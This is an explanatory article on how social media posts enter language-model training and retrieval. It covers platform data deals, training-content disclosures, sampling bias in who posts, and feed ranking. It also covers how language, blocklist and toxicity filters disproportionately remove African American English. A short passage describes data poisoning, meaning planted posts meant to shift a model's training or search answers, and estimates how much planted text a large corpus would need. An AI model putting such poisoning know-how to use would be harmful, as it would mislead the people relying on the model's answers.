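# Training AI on Social Media Data: Bias, Live Posts and What Changes as Models Grow

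## How social media posts get into AI models

Social media data means the posts, replies and reaction counts that people leave on platforms such as X, Reddit, Facebook and Instagram. AI companies train large language models on this data and let finished models search it while answering questions. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Grok and Meta AI, writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Posts are plentiful and recent, and they show how people talk when nobody is editing them. Many are also wrong, and the damage a wrong post does depends largely on whether the model was trained on it or found it in a search.

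### Tokens, parameters and loss

Before a model can process a post, software splits it into tokens. In its public statement on training data, Meta describes a token as a small piece of data, which in text is a word or part of a word and in video is a stretch of milliseconds. A short post has perhaps thirty tokens.

Parameters are the numbers inside the model that turn the tokens so far into a prediction of the next one. SpaceX, in its *S-1/A*, a stock-market filing by the company that owns the developer of Grok, defines them as internal values that training adjusts so that the model can recognise patterns in data. The adjusting works like this. The model gives a probability to every possible next token. The training program looks up the token that really came next and computes the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicted it. For a single token the loss is −log p, where p is the probability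 the model gave to the right one. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. Over a text of N tokens the program takes the average:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Training then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss L, and moves on to the next batch of text. The formula for L doesn't measure whether the text is true, so where people usually write a popular falsehood, a model that predicts the falsehood has a lower loss than one that predicts the correction.

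Scale covers the number of parameters, the number of training tokens and the computing power a developer uses. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters. Inkling, which Thinking Machines Lab released in July 2026, has 975 billion, of which 41 billion are active at a time, and was trained on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video (Willison, 2026). Capability is how well a model performs tasks. It usually rises with scale, but developers can also change it by training a model further without changing its size.

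### One false post, four routes

Suppose an account on X falsely claims that the drinking water in a town called Eastmere contains lead, and forty thousand people like the post.

Most social media posts that enter a model do so through pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token of an enormous body of text. SpacexAI, the developer of Grok (called xAI until the summer of 2026), reports in its *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) that the model's training text came to more than 10 trillion tokens, including X posts. A thirty-token post is less than three trillionths of that text and will usually leave no detectable trace. A trace is more likely if thousands of accounts repeat the post's claim, or if almost nothing else online mentions its subject. Any trace is stored in the model's parameters and can affect any conversation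 for as long as people use the model. OpenAI states that it trains each new generation from scratch on a new dataset, so an old error returns only if the new dataset contains it, either in the original post or in text that an older model wrote.

Continual pretraining brings a finished model up to date with more of the same next-token training. It also changes the parameters, but each post counts for more because there is less new text. SpaceX counts about 350 million posts a day on X. At thirty tokens each, that is roughly ten billion tokens. If a company updated a model on one day of X posts, the Eastmere post's share of the training text would be about a thousand times its share of a ten-trillion-token corpus.

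In post-training, developers use example answers, human ratings or other feedback to shape how a model answers. On its help page about Grok, X says it may share public posts, the engagement on those posts, and people's conversations with Grok for training and fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples). If a user who has opted out gives a conversation a thumbs up or thumbs down, X may still train on that conversation. If a developer treated well-liked posts as examples of good writing, the Eastmere post, with its forty thousand likes, would push the model towards a short, alarming and certain tone, whether or not the model learned the claim about lead. X does not explain on that page how training uses the engagement figures.

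Live retrieval does not change the model's parameters. When someone asks whether the water in Eastmere is safe, a search tool fetches the post, and the system adds its text to the model's input with the question. The answer may well repeat the claim, but the next person who asks with search switched off gets an answer unaffected by the post. This makes the error easier to undo, though if ten thousand people ask the same question that evening, the same search can mislead all of them. X may also use Grok's answers as training material, so a wrong answer based on a search result can affect the parameters of a later model.

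### "Real-time" access and real-time training

Public claims about AI and social media often treat these routes as one. The subtitle of *Real-Time Knowledge* (March 2026), an article by the software company Flowith, calls Grok-4.20 "the Fastest Learning AI in the World". The article bases its argument on Grok's connection to the stream of posts on X. Such a connection lets a model look things up but does not by itself teach the model anything.

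xAI tells programmers in its technical documentation that Grok has no knowledge of events beyond its training data unless they switch on its web or X search tools. In September 2026, the company gave May 2026 as Grok 4.7's cut-off, the date at which the model's knowledge ends. OpenAI likewise presents web search as the way to get information from after a model's cut-off.

Grok could search posts on X before X said it used them for training. When Elon Musk announced in November 2023 that Grok had "real-time access" to information through X, in a post that Social Media Today reproduced, he was describing search. X had added a right to train AI on user data to its privacy policy that summer, as Fortune (2023) reported, but it stated that Grok "has not been pre-trained on X data (including public X posts)". Thurrott quoted that line while reporting that X had since begun using public posts for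 training and fine-tuning. MacRumors' *X Training Grok AI On Tweets Without Notifying Users* (2024) shows that X's notice covered only people's interactions with Grok in late June 2024, but also covered their posts by 26 July. Training on posts was the default, and the Swiss data protection regulator, the FDPIC, dates the opt-out to 16 July 2024. Two years later, SpacexAI listed X posts among the pretraining data of Grok 4.5.

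### From Reddit links to the platforms' own models

Social media first shaped training data indirectly. To train GPT-2, OpenAI built a corpus called WebText from web pages that Reddit posts linked to. It included a page only if the post had at least three "karma" (roughly upvotes minus downvotes), which it took as evidence that someone had found the page worth reading. After cleaning, the corpus held about eight million documents. WebText did not contain the Reddit discussions, but it relied on Reddit users' judgement about what to read, so engagement served as a quality filter from the start.

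Platforms later began selling access to their users' conversations. Reddit signed a licensing deal with Google in February 2024 and another with OpenAI that May. OpenAI said it would receive "real-time, structured, and unique content", according to RetailWire's *OpenAI Secures Agreement To Train AI Using Reddit Data* (2024). Such a feed can be used for both training and live retrieval, so the existence of a deal does not show how a given post is used. In the autumn of 2024, X made similar deals possible with a policy that let outside "collaborators" train on its users' data, as Morris (2024) reported. Investors had hoped for more growth in this market, and Reddit's shares fell 21% in the summer of 2026 after the company announced no new data licences with its quarterly results, according to The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026).

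Companies that own both a platform and a model need no licence. Meta disclosed in *Privacy Matters* (September 2023) that its new AI features were trained partly on public Instagram and Facebook posts, including both text and photos. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told Reuters that publicly available posts made up the "vast majority" of the training data for its assistants, according to Axios' *Meta says its AI trains on your Instagram posts* (2023). GZERO Media reported, after a Meta executive gave evidence to Australian legislators, that the Facebook material goes back to 2007. In April 2025, Meta announced a plan to use European users' public posts as well, but not private WhatsApp messages, as Fortune reported in *European users' public content and conversations will be used by Meta* (2025).

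### What the companies disclose now

European Union law now requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the summary must list all large publicly available datasets used. These summaries are the best first-hand evidence available, but they give little detail.

SpacexAI is the most explicit about posts. The first version of xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), from July 2026, listed "social media posts" among the text. The 12 August revision lists "X social media posts", along with images and video from X. The company says it does not train on data from X users who have opted out. It made the next model, Grok 4.6, by additional post-training of Grok 4.5, so both models share the same pretraining posts. Meta lists publicly shared Instagram and Facebook posts in its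 *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the model Muse Spark, and in its general statement on training data it says it adds such content on a rolling basis.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) names no social platform. It lists Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), OpenAI's own crawling, partnerships, user interactions and synthetic data, meaning text that other models wrote. Its closest reference to a forum is "community and general-interest sites". OpenAI has an agreement with Reddit, so the training data may still include social media posts.

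None of the three companies gives the share of posts in its training text. AIAL, an AI accountability research group in Dublin, reviewed the field just after enforcement began and found that no provider had indicated which specific websites it crawls (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). SpacexAI's August revision does name X, its sister platform, but that addition gives no information about Reddit or Facebook. In December 2025 the company also sued to block a Californian transparency law, arguing that training datasets are trade secrets (*xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, Bloomberg Government, 2025).

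### Four ways for a post to be wrong

The Eastmere post could be false for quite different reasons, and a remedy that suits one of them may do nothing for another.

It could be noise, an error with no consistent direction. The person posting may have meant Westmere and typed Eastmere. Others will make the opposite mistake or get both names right, so the errors tend to cancel out as the number of posts grows.

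Bias is error in a consistent direction. People in Eastmere post about their water when it tastes odd, but have no reason to post when it's fine. A model trained on these posts would give an alarming picture of the town's water even if every post were honest, and collecting ten times as many posts from the same people would reinforce that picture.

A stale claim was once true but no longer is. Eastmere, for example, may have had lead pipes and replaced them last spring. Every model has this problem to some degree, because months pass between the end of data collection and release. xAI gives the cut-off of Grok 4.5 as 1 February 2026, and the model reached the European market on 14 July. The company's EU summary mentions data from as late as June, possibly because post-training added later material, but the company does not explain the difference. Brave's *API glossary* calls the version that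 is hardest to notice "silent staleness", in which a model without retrieval may keep answering from old information.

Some people plant text on social media. For example, a seller of water filters might run two hundred accounts that all post worries about lead. Xiong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity*, distinguish misinformation, which people share without meaning harm, from disinformation, which someone creates to cause harm. The two may have identical wording. Researchers call it data poisoning when someone plants text to change a model's behaviour through its training data. Text planted for a search tool to find can affect a model's answers without any training.

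### Does size make it better or worse?

As models get larger and more capable, the errors they take from social media data may grow, shrink or stay the same. There is no good reason to expect all four problems to change in the same way.

Noise should shrink as the corpus grows, since there are more posts to outweigh a stray one, but a model with more parameters can also store more, including odd individual posts. Bias does not average out. A better predictor may reproduce the lean of its data more exactly, though it may also get better at recognizing who is speaking, which post-training could use. Staleness depends more on the training cut-off than on the parameter count. A huge model with a May cut-off has seen no more posts from June than a small one with the same cut-off. A more capable model may make better use of a search tool, but a huge one costs more to retrain.

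A larger training set makes it harder to influence a model with planted text if an attacker has to supply a fixed share of the data. For example, 0.001% of ten trillion tokens is 100 million tokens, or more than three million short posts. But a larger training set offers no protection if a fixed number of posts is enough however large the data is.

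## Finding out whose posts are in the data

A developer can't learn from the Eastmere posts alone how many residents had no complaint about their water. Measuring that kind of bias requires information from outside the posts. A developer can start with surveys of who uses a platform, then find out which users write the most and which posts the ranking algorithm (the software that selects and orders posts for each reader) shows people. It also needs a rough estimate of how many accounts are bots.

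### Who uses the platform

Between January and June 2026, Pew Research Center asked a representative sample of 5,511 American adults which platforms they ever use, and 18% named X, down from 21% a year earlier.

| Share who ever use it | Facebook | Reddit | X |
|---|---|---|---|
| All US adults | 70% | 25% | 18% |
| Ages 18–29 | 69% | 40% | 31% |
| Ages 65 and over | 59% | 6% | 7% |
| Men | 63% | 27% | 23% |
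| Women | 77% | 23% | 14% |
| High school or less | 67% | 12% | 14% |
| College graduates | 70% | 36% | 22% |
| Republicans and leaners | 74% | 20% | 20% |
| Democrats and leaners | 68% | 32% | 19% |

Facebook's users come closest to matching the adult population, though more of them are women than men. College graduates are three times as likely to use Reddit as people who stopped at high school. Combining platforms offsets some of these skews, since Facebook draws more women and X more men. But all three have too few people over 65, so combining them won't correct that shortage. Who uses each platform also changes over time. Pew Research Center's *Americans' Social Media Use 2025* (2025) lists Reddit among the platforms with growing use, so ten years of Reddit posts come from several rather different groups of users.

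On X, the two parties are almost level. Anyone who stopped at this table would expect a politically balanced stream of posts, and would be wrong, because using a platform and writing on it are different things. (The table also covers only Americans, while models train on posts from everywhere.)

### Who writes the posts

In the summer of 2021, Pew Research Center analysed the tweets of a representative sample of American adults on Twitter (now X). The most active quarter wrote 97% of the sample's tweets. They posted a median of 65 tweets a month, compared with zero for the other three quarters. If posting is still that concentrated and 18% of American adults use X, fewer than one in twenty American adults writes nearly everything that Americans post there.

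It probably holds, at least roughly. Pecile, Di Martino and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Structural Inequality of Online Interactions Across Platforms*, followed posting and engagement on X, YouTube and Gab, a lightly moderated network. They split each dataset into five-day windows and computed a Gini index for each window, which is 0 when all users have the same amount and approaches 1 when one user has everything. They took logarithms first because the plain index is so close to 1 on this kind of data that it hardly changes. Inequality stayed stable within each platform. Their largest X dataset, on the war in Ukraine, has 87 million posts by 7 million users from 2022 and 2023. Because the datasets are collections of posts, the finding covers only people who post.

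Pecile and colleagues also found that the attention posts receive is more consistently uneven than posting itself. Pew's 2021 figures suggest that the people who post the most are not the ones who get the most attention. In a typical month, all of a high-volume tweeter's posts together drew an average of 37 likes and one retweet, or about one like for every two tweets. A developer who takes every post gets mostly the posts of prolific users, while choosing posts by their likes yields mostly those of popular users, and neither group is a cross-section of users.

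When a few people write most of the posts, the average opinion in the data can be skewed if they think differently from everyone else, as they often do on politics. *What a New Study Reveals About the 'Production-Consumption Gap' on Social Media* (Iyer, 2025) summarises a paper by Lisa Oswald and colleagues, which compares the most outspoken users to the tip of an iceberg. What these users post can mislead observers, including social scientists and legislators, about which way the majority leans and how widely opinions vary. A language model learns from the same posts.

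### What the ranking algorithm promotes

A ranking algorithm changes which posts people see, and therefore which ones get likes, but not which posts exist. So ranking matters less to a developer who takes the full archive than to one who gathers posts from a feed, trains on popular posts or treats likes as a mark of quality.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, measured the effect in February 2023 with 806 American Twitter users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets, mixed together in random order. The algorithm's selection expressed more anger than the chronological set, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the other political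 side, by 0.24. Among political tweets, the gap in anger was 0.75 standard deviations. An earlier version of the paper reports that 62% of the political tweets the algorithm chose expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility to the other side, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological set.

The participants also answered whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. They liked the algorithm's choices very slightly better for tweets in general (0.06 standard deviations), but less for political tweets (−0.18). Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranked feed kept people on the site for longer, so these results make it harder to treat engagement as a sign of approval.

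When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the same tweets by what people said they wanted, anger and partisanship fell. Most of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents, so ranking by stated preferences also introduces bias. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users, and it covered two weeks.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) looked further down the feed in a later experiment, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In 2023, they had several hundred American users run a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts under the algorithmic and chronological settings. The median post had 933 likes in the algorithmic feed and 40 in the chronological one. News organisations wrote 27% of the posts in the chronological feed but only 11% in the algorithmic one, while political activists' share rose from 22% to 27%. Conservative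 posts gained more share than liberal ones (2.9 percentage points against 1.0), although liberal posts remained the larger group in both feeds. For a developer, the drop in news is arguably the bigger problem, because news posts are the most likely to have had an editor.

The chronological feed isn't a clean baseline either, because using the algorithmic feed can change whom people follow. Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned users to the chronological or algorithmic feed for seven weeks. Those who moved from the chronological to the algorithmic feed began following more conservative activists. At the end, their chronological feeds held 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. That last figure comes from a small sample, and the estimated difference is 9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.6 to 15.5.

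To find out what X shows someone with no history, Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2024), in *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, set up 120 accounts before the 2024 presidential election. Thirty followed left-leaning media and politicians, thirty followed right-leaning ones, thirty a balanced mix and thirty nobody. A program read each account's "For You" feed four times a day from 2 October to 19 November and gathered 9.79 million tweets. The researchers then calculated how much exposure each author received, giving more weight to tweets nearer the top of the feed.

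Among the twenty authors recommended most to the accounts that followed nobody, right-leaning authors received 30% of the exposure and left-leaning authors 13%. Among the top hundred, they received 31% and 21%. Balanced accounts saw a roughly even mix, and partisan accounts saw more of their own side. In every group, a few popular authors received a large share of the exposure, with an average Gini index above 0.45.

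So a developer who opened a new account that autumn and saved whatever X recommended would have collected right-leaning material, while one who first followed a few Democrats would have collected left-leaning material. The audit's accounts never clicked on anything, and its results describe the feed only on the dates it covered, since the period was unusually political and X can change its algorithm at any time.

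The kind of engagement matters too. In the same autumn, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the feeds of 715 American users with the values they said they held, such as tradition or caring for others. The accounts people followed fitted their values fairly well, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. The posts that X's algorithm promoted from those accounts correlated at −0.15, so on average the algorithm promoted what people said they valued less. Likes and reposts fitted people's values, but replies barely did, and for Democrats they ran slightly the other way, since people reply to things that annoy them. Replies made up under 7% of the engagement in the study, but X's published code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like.

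Epstein and colleagues think this could be a loop, in which people argue with a post and the algorithm shows them more like it, but they haven't tested the cause. Whatever the cause, likes and replies in training data measure different things, and adding them into one "engagement" score mixes approval with irritation.

### How many accounts are automated

The count of automated accounts is the weakest of the four checks because it relies on an old estimate from Twitter itself. Before its sale in 2022, the company told investors that false or spam accounts made up fewer than 5% of its daily users.

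Even a correct estimate of the share of accounts that are automated would not give their share of posts. Suppose 5% of accounts are automated and each posts twenty times as often as a typical person. For every 100 accounts, the five automated ones write 100 posts while the 95 people write 95, so just over half the posts are automated. A developer therefore needs posting rates by type of account, which the platform is better placed to supply than anyone outside it. In the audit by Ye and colleagues, three researchers kept about 120 automated accounts running through an election, which gives some idea of how easy such accounts are to operate, although these only read posts. A count of bots also misses AI-written posts from real people's accounts.

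### Why more posts do not help

Even a corpus of billions of posts may not be representative. Meng (2018) explains why in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*.

Take a population of N people. Let G be each person's answer to a question (1 for yes, 0 for no), and let R be 1 if that person's answer reaches the dataset and 0 if it doesn't. The share of people recorded is f. The average in the dataset is the mean of R×G divided by f. Subtracting the true average leaves the covariance of R and G, divided by f. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1−f)), which gives

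$$\text{error} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma$$

Here ρ is the correlation between being recorded and the answer, and σ is the standard deviation of the answers. The formula is an exact algebraic identity, so it holds however people came to be in the data. But it assumes that their recorded answers are honest, which is doubtful for posts.

Meng applied it to the 2016 American election. In a large political survey, he estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between responding and supporting Donald Trump, which is very small by most standards. With a correlation of that size, a survey answered by 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would be off by about 2.5 percentage points if opinion were split evenly. The square root of 0.99/0.01 is 9.95 and σ is 0.5, so the error is 0.005 × 9.95 × 0.5, or about 0.025.

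A random sample of about 400 people has a typical error of 2.5 points, and the 2.3 million responses are no more accurate than that. The usual formula gives a margin of error of 0.06 points for 2.3 million responses, so an analyst who relied on it would be confident in an estimate that was off by about forty times the stated margin.

The correlation ρ is easier to picture as a difference in response rates. If 1.05% of one side responds and 0.95% of the other, the data shows a 52.5 to 47.5 split in an evenly divided country, and ρ is 0.005. If ten times as much data is collected in the same way, so that 10.5% and 9.5% respond, the split is still 52.5 to 47.5. The square root in the formula has shrunk to 3, but ρ has risen to about 0.017, which cancels the gain. Extra data does reduce the error if ρ stays the same while f rises, but that requires the new respondents to be less skewed toward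 one side than the people already in the data. And if the extra posts come from the same prolific accounts, the share of people recorded doesn't rise.

Meng also showed that if ρ stays fixed, a sample's error grows relative to that of a random sample of the same size, in proportion to the square root of the population. When ρ is 0.005, the error is half that of a random sample for a town of 10,000 people and about 76 times that of a random sample for the American electorate.

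*Unrepresentative Big Surveys* (2021), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, discusses why a dataset covering 99% of a population must be nearly right. Big datasets that fall well short of 99% have little of that protection from error. For example, Bradley and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2021 that a very large survey of Facebook users had overstated how many American adults were vaccinated against Covid-19.

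Nobody can compute ρ from the dataset alone, because everyone in it has R equal to 1. Meng could estimate it only because the election supplied the true result. For social media data, the closest substitute for an election result is a good random survey, which can reveal an error in a billion posts with only a few thousand responses.

### What reweighting can repair

If a developer knows which groups are over-represented, it can count their posts for less. Suppose a group makes up 30% of the population but writes 60% of the posts. Within the group 70% hold some view, and among everyone else 40% do. The posts show

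0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 40% = 58%,

while the true figure is

0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 40% = 49%.

Each group's weight is its share of the population divided by its share of the posts. That is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 for the overrepresented group and 0.7/0.4 = 1.75 for everyone else, and the weighted average is 49%. In training, the developer would show the model each post from everyone else 3.5 times as often as a post from the overrepresented group.

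Weighting works only if the people who post resemble the people in their group who don't. Suppose a group makes up 30% of the population, and a quarter of its members post. If 70% of those posters hold a view but only 50% of the group's other members do, the group's true figure is 55%. If 40% of everyone else holds the view, the population's figure is 0.3 × 55% + 0.7 × 40% = 44.5%, but the weighted posts still show 49%. The data would not reveal this gap, and silent majorities like this one are normal on X because a quarter of its American users produce so much of its content.

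Posts also don't come labeled with their authors' age, schooling or party. A developer that wants to weight posts by these traits has to guess them from profiles and wording, and those guesses add errors.

### How the skew reaches a model

A model trained on the posts in this example has the lowest loss if it learns 58%. If a sentence in the data ends with one of two words, one for each side, a model that gives the view most posts express a probability of 0.58 has an average loss of 0.680 on that word. A model that gives it 0.49, its true share of the population, has an average loss of 0.697. Training therefore pushes the model slightly but steadily away from the true share.

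In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023), Feng and colleagues tested whether political lean passes from training data to models, and then to tools built on them. They further trained two existing models, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, on left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning text, using news sites in some runs and Reddit in others. Then they scored the models on a political questionnaire. The models tended to move towards the lean of their new text, mostly by small amounts. Hate-speech detectors built on the left-trained and right-trained models also differed in which targets of abuse they protected best.

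The experiment is good evidence that a lean can pass from posts to a model, but it is weak evidence of how much passes today. Each model's training concentrated on one side's posts, whereas X posts are an undisclosed share of Grok's ten trillion tokens. Both models were also tiny by current standards, so the experiment can't show whether the effect grows with scale.

The reweighting example suggests that greater capability may help with one of its two errors but not the other. A more capable model may infer from wording which group a poster belongs to, and learn 70% for one group and 40% for the other, where a weaker model learns only the blend. Given the right population shares, which it might have learned from published surveys, it could then calculate 49% by itself. But the silent members' 50% isn't in the posts, so a model of any size would need other data to learn it.

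### What an outsider can check

People outside the company that trains the model can do almost none of these checks. The European Union summaries may name a platform, but they don't show which countries its posts came from or whether likes affected the selection. California's AB 2013, which xAI sued to block, required developers to publish a general description of their training datasets by January 2026. The description covers the sources or owners of the data, the rough number of data points and when the developer collected them. Readers could at least use the collection dates to tell which years' users to look up. The law doesn't require a breakdown of the people who wrote the posts.

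An outsider can still test the model's answers by asking it questions from a recent random survey and comparing its estimates of public opinion with the published results. A gap of nine points on one question could come from the posts, from other training text or from post-training. If the estimates consistently lean towards the views of the groups that use Reddit or X most, the posts are a more likely cause, but only the developer can confirm this, by training a model without the posts.

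## Filtering and labelling posts

Before training, developers discard most of the text they collect, and their filters can skew a set of posts further. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examines C4, a public corpus that many developers have trained on. C4's makers started with 1.4 trillion tokens of English web text from April 2019 and kept 156 billion, about one token in nine.

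A typical pipeline detects each text's language, removes duplicates, drops texts that contain blocked words, and scores the rest for toxicity and quality. Developers designed most of these steps for web pages. Posts are shorter and less formal, so the same settings can affect them quite differently.

### Language and length

A language detector is a small classifier that estimates which language a text is in. *KréyoLID From Language Identification Towards Language Mining* (2025) describes one common design, in which software runs the detector on every line of a web crawl and keeps a line if the detector's confidence passes a threshold. C4's makers required 99% confidence that a page was English.

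A short post gives a language detector little evidence. "Je to obrovský problém" ("It is a huge problem") is correct in both Czech and Slovak, as *CHALIS* (2026) points out, so no detector can tell from the sentence alone which language the writer meant. On web text, detectors often mistake a smaller language for a larger related one, so these errors are biased and don't average out. *How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?* (2026) notes that detectors with the best benchmark scores still often struggle on noisy web text.

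Language detection is less reliable on social media. In *Detecting Linguistic Diversity on Social Media* (2025), two detectors disagreed 76,007 times. Most of the tweets that one labelled te reo Māori were labelled Tongan by the other. People posting in African languages often mix several in one message, and *AfriHate* (2025) trained its own detector because existing ones were so inaccurate on such posts.

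Language detectors can also fail within English. African American English, which many Black Americans and some other people use, has its own grammar. Its speakers may say "he be driving" to mean that he drives regularly, or "he at home" without "is". *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) cites earlier work which found that widely used detectors were more likely to misclassify this variety as not English.

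Length rules are even less precise. C4 excludes every line with fewer than three words or no closing punctuation, and every page with fewer than five sentences. The Eastmere post would be removed if it were a page by itself, while a long discussion thread might be kept without its unpunctuated lines. A developer with an archive of single posts needs looser rules. *AfriHate* removed only retweets, duplicates and tweets of fewer than three words.

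### Duplicates

Removing exact duplicates works well against crude spam. If the water-filter seller's two hundred accounts all post the same sentence, only one copy stays in the corpus. The same happens when two hundred residents each reply "mine tastes fine", so the model loses evidence of how common that experience is.

Near-duplicates are harder to catch when texts are short. One method splits each text into overlapping runs of three words, then divides the number of runs two texts share by the total number of distinct runs across the two. A ten-word post has eight runs. Changing one word in the middle alters three of them, so the two versions share five runs out of eleven, a similarity of 0.45. The same change in a 500-word page leaves 495 shared runs out of 501, or 0.99. With a cut-off of 0.8, the software would remove the copied page but keep both posts. Settings vary between systems,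 but changing one word always affects a larger share of a short text, so a spammer who changes one word per post could get a whole campaign through.

### Blocklists

A blocklist filter drops any text that contains a word on a list. C4's list was first used to keep bad words out of a search engine's suggestions, and it includes "sex". Dodge and colleagues sampled 100,000 pages that the filter had removed and grouped them by topic. Only 31% of the pages fell into largely sexual groups, while others were about medicine, science, law or politics.

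They then estimated each page's dialect with a statistical model that other researchers had built from 60 million tweets and American census data. The blocklist had removed 42% of the pages classed as African American English, 32% of those classed as Hispanic-aligned English and 6.2% of those classed as White-aligned English.

The model behind these percentages is imprecise. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked three speakers of African American English to read C4 texts that the same model had assigned to their dialect. The speakers found features of the dialect in fewer than half of the texts, and in only 23% of those the model had labelled with the highest confidence. Many of the texts without these features were lists of search terms or names of rappers. So some of the 42% was probably not African American English.

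The blocklist is also only part of the reason C4 has so little of the dialect. By Deas and colleagues' count, the dialect accounts for 0.11% of C4's documents without the blocklist and 0.07% with it.

### Toxicity labels

A toxicity classifier estimates how likely people are to find a text insulting, obscene or threatening, and the developer removes texts that score above a chosen threshold. The classifier learns from examples that people have labelled, so it also learns the labellers' misjudgements.

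Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, studied two collections of tweets that researchers often used to train hate speech classifiers. In one, with about 25,000 tweets, the label "offensive" had a correlation of 0.42 with signs of African American English. A classifier trained on that collection wrongly flagged 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English and 9.0% of those in White-aligned English. For a classifier trained on the other collection, the rates of wrongly labelling tweets "abusive" were 26.0% and 4.5%, respectively.

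The smaller collection came from a search for tweets containing terms from a hate-speech database, so ordinary posts would give different rates. But Sap and colleagues also ran their classifiers on a general collection of 56 million tweets, and those in African American English were still more than twice as likely to be labelled "offensive" or "abusive". The 46.3% may be too low, because the test counted the classifier as correct when it agreed with labellers who had wrongly called a tweet offensive.

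Some of the labelling errors come from missing context. Sap and colleagues asked new workers, three-quarters of whom were white, whether tweets could offend anyone. For tweets in African American English, 42.5% of the answers were yes, but the figure fell to 33.1% when the instructions mentioned the likely dialect.

### What unequal errors do to a dataset

Suppose a developer collects 100,000 posts, 10,000 in African American English and 90,000 in White-aligned English. A tenth of the posts in each group are offensive, and a classifier catches 90% of these. It also wrongly flags 46.3% of the inoffensive posts in African American English and 9.0% of those in White-aligned English, the false-positive rates that Sap and colleagues measured.

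| | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| Posts collected | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| Inoffensive posts | 9,000 | 81,000 |
| Inoffensive posts wrongly removed | 4,167 | 7,290 |
| Offensive posts missed | 100 | 900 |
| Posts kept | 4,933 | 74,610 |
| Share of the filtered dataset | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| Offensive share of the posts kept | 2.0% | 1.2% |

Filtering reduces African American English from 10% of the dataset to 6.2%. Posts in the two groups were equally likely to be offensive before filtering, but the dialect's remaining posts are more likely to be offensive than the other group's, because the classifier removed so many of its harmless ones. A model trained on this dataset could learn a link between dialect and offence that the filter created.

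Collecting more posts doesn't help, since a billion posts would give the same percentages. If a group's share is s before filtering and s′ afterwards, and the filter keeps a fraction k₁ of that group and k₂ of everyone else, then

$$\frac{s'}{1-s'} = \frac{s}{1-s} \times \frac{k_1}{k_2}$$

Here k₁/k₂ is 0.493/0.829, or about 0.6. The removal rates for the C4 blocklist give a similar ratio of 0.58/0.938, or about 0.62. If a pipeline used both filters and their errors were independent, the dialect's share would drop from 10% to 3.9%. Real filters catch many of the same posts, so the drop would probably be smaller.

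The developer could restore the 10% by showing the model each surviving dialect post about 1.7 times, but this wouldn't bring back the kinds of posts the filter removed. Of the dialect features that Deas and colleagues looked for, dropping "is" was the most common in the version of C4 without the blocklist, but it was far less common in the filtered version.

### Quality classifiers and newer audits

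A quality classifier keeps texts that resemble a reference collection. For GPT-3, OpenAI's references were Wikipedia, books and WebText, a corpus of web pages that Reddit users had upvoted. Reddit votes therefore helped set the standard for later web text, although a good Reddit post doesn't look much like an encyclopedia article.

A text with a high quality score can still be harmful. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) ran seven filters over web pages from August 2024. A quality classifier built on a public copy of WebText removed about 45% of the sentences but left 69% of those that other filters had flagged as harmful. One built on Wikipedia removed 15% and left at least 90% of the flagged sentences. These classifiers also don't check facts, so rewriting the Eastmere rumour in the style of a news report might well improve its score.

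Stranisci and Hardmeier also counted the mentions of well-known people in the sentences each filter removed. C4's blocklist removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. A toxicity classifier used on Dolma, another public corpus, removed 0.9% and 0.3%, respectively. Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier from Google's sister company Jigsaw, removed very little, and at almost the same rate for both groups. The quality classifiers removed more mentions of men than of women. These counts cover people written about on web pages, who may differ from the people whose posts a filter would remove.

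The toxicity filters also disagreed about what to remove. A tool called profanity-check flagged only 36% of the sentences that the Dolma classifier flagged. A developer who picks one of these tools is therefore choosing which harms to remove, perhaps without realising it.

Deas and colleagues' 2025 audit of dialect bias is more up to date than the work of Sap and Dodge. They tested sixteen language, toxicity and quality filters on equal numbers of texts in African American English and White-aligned English from a large, lightly filtered web crawl. Thirteen of the filters were more likely to remove the African American English. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as a reference, so a formal reference collection doesn't always produce this bias.

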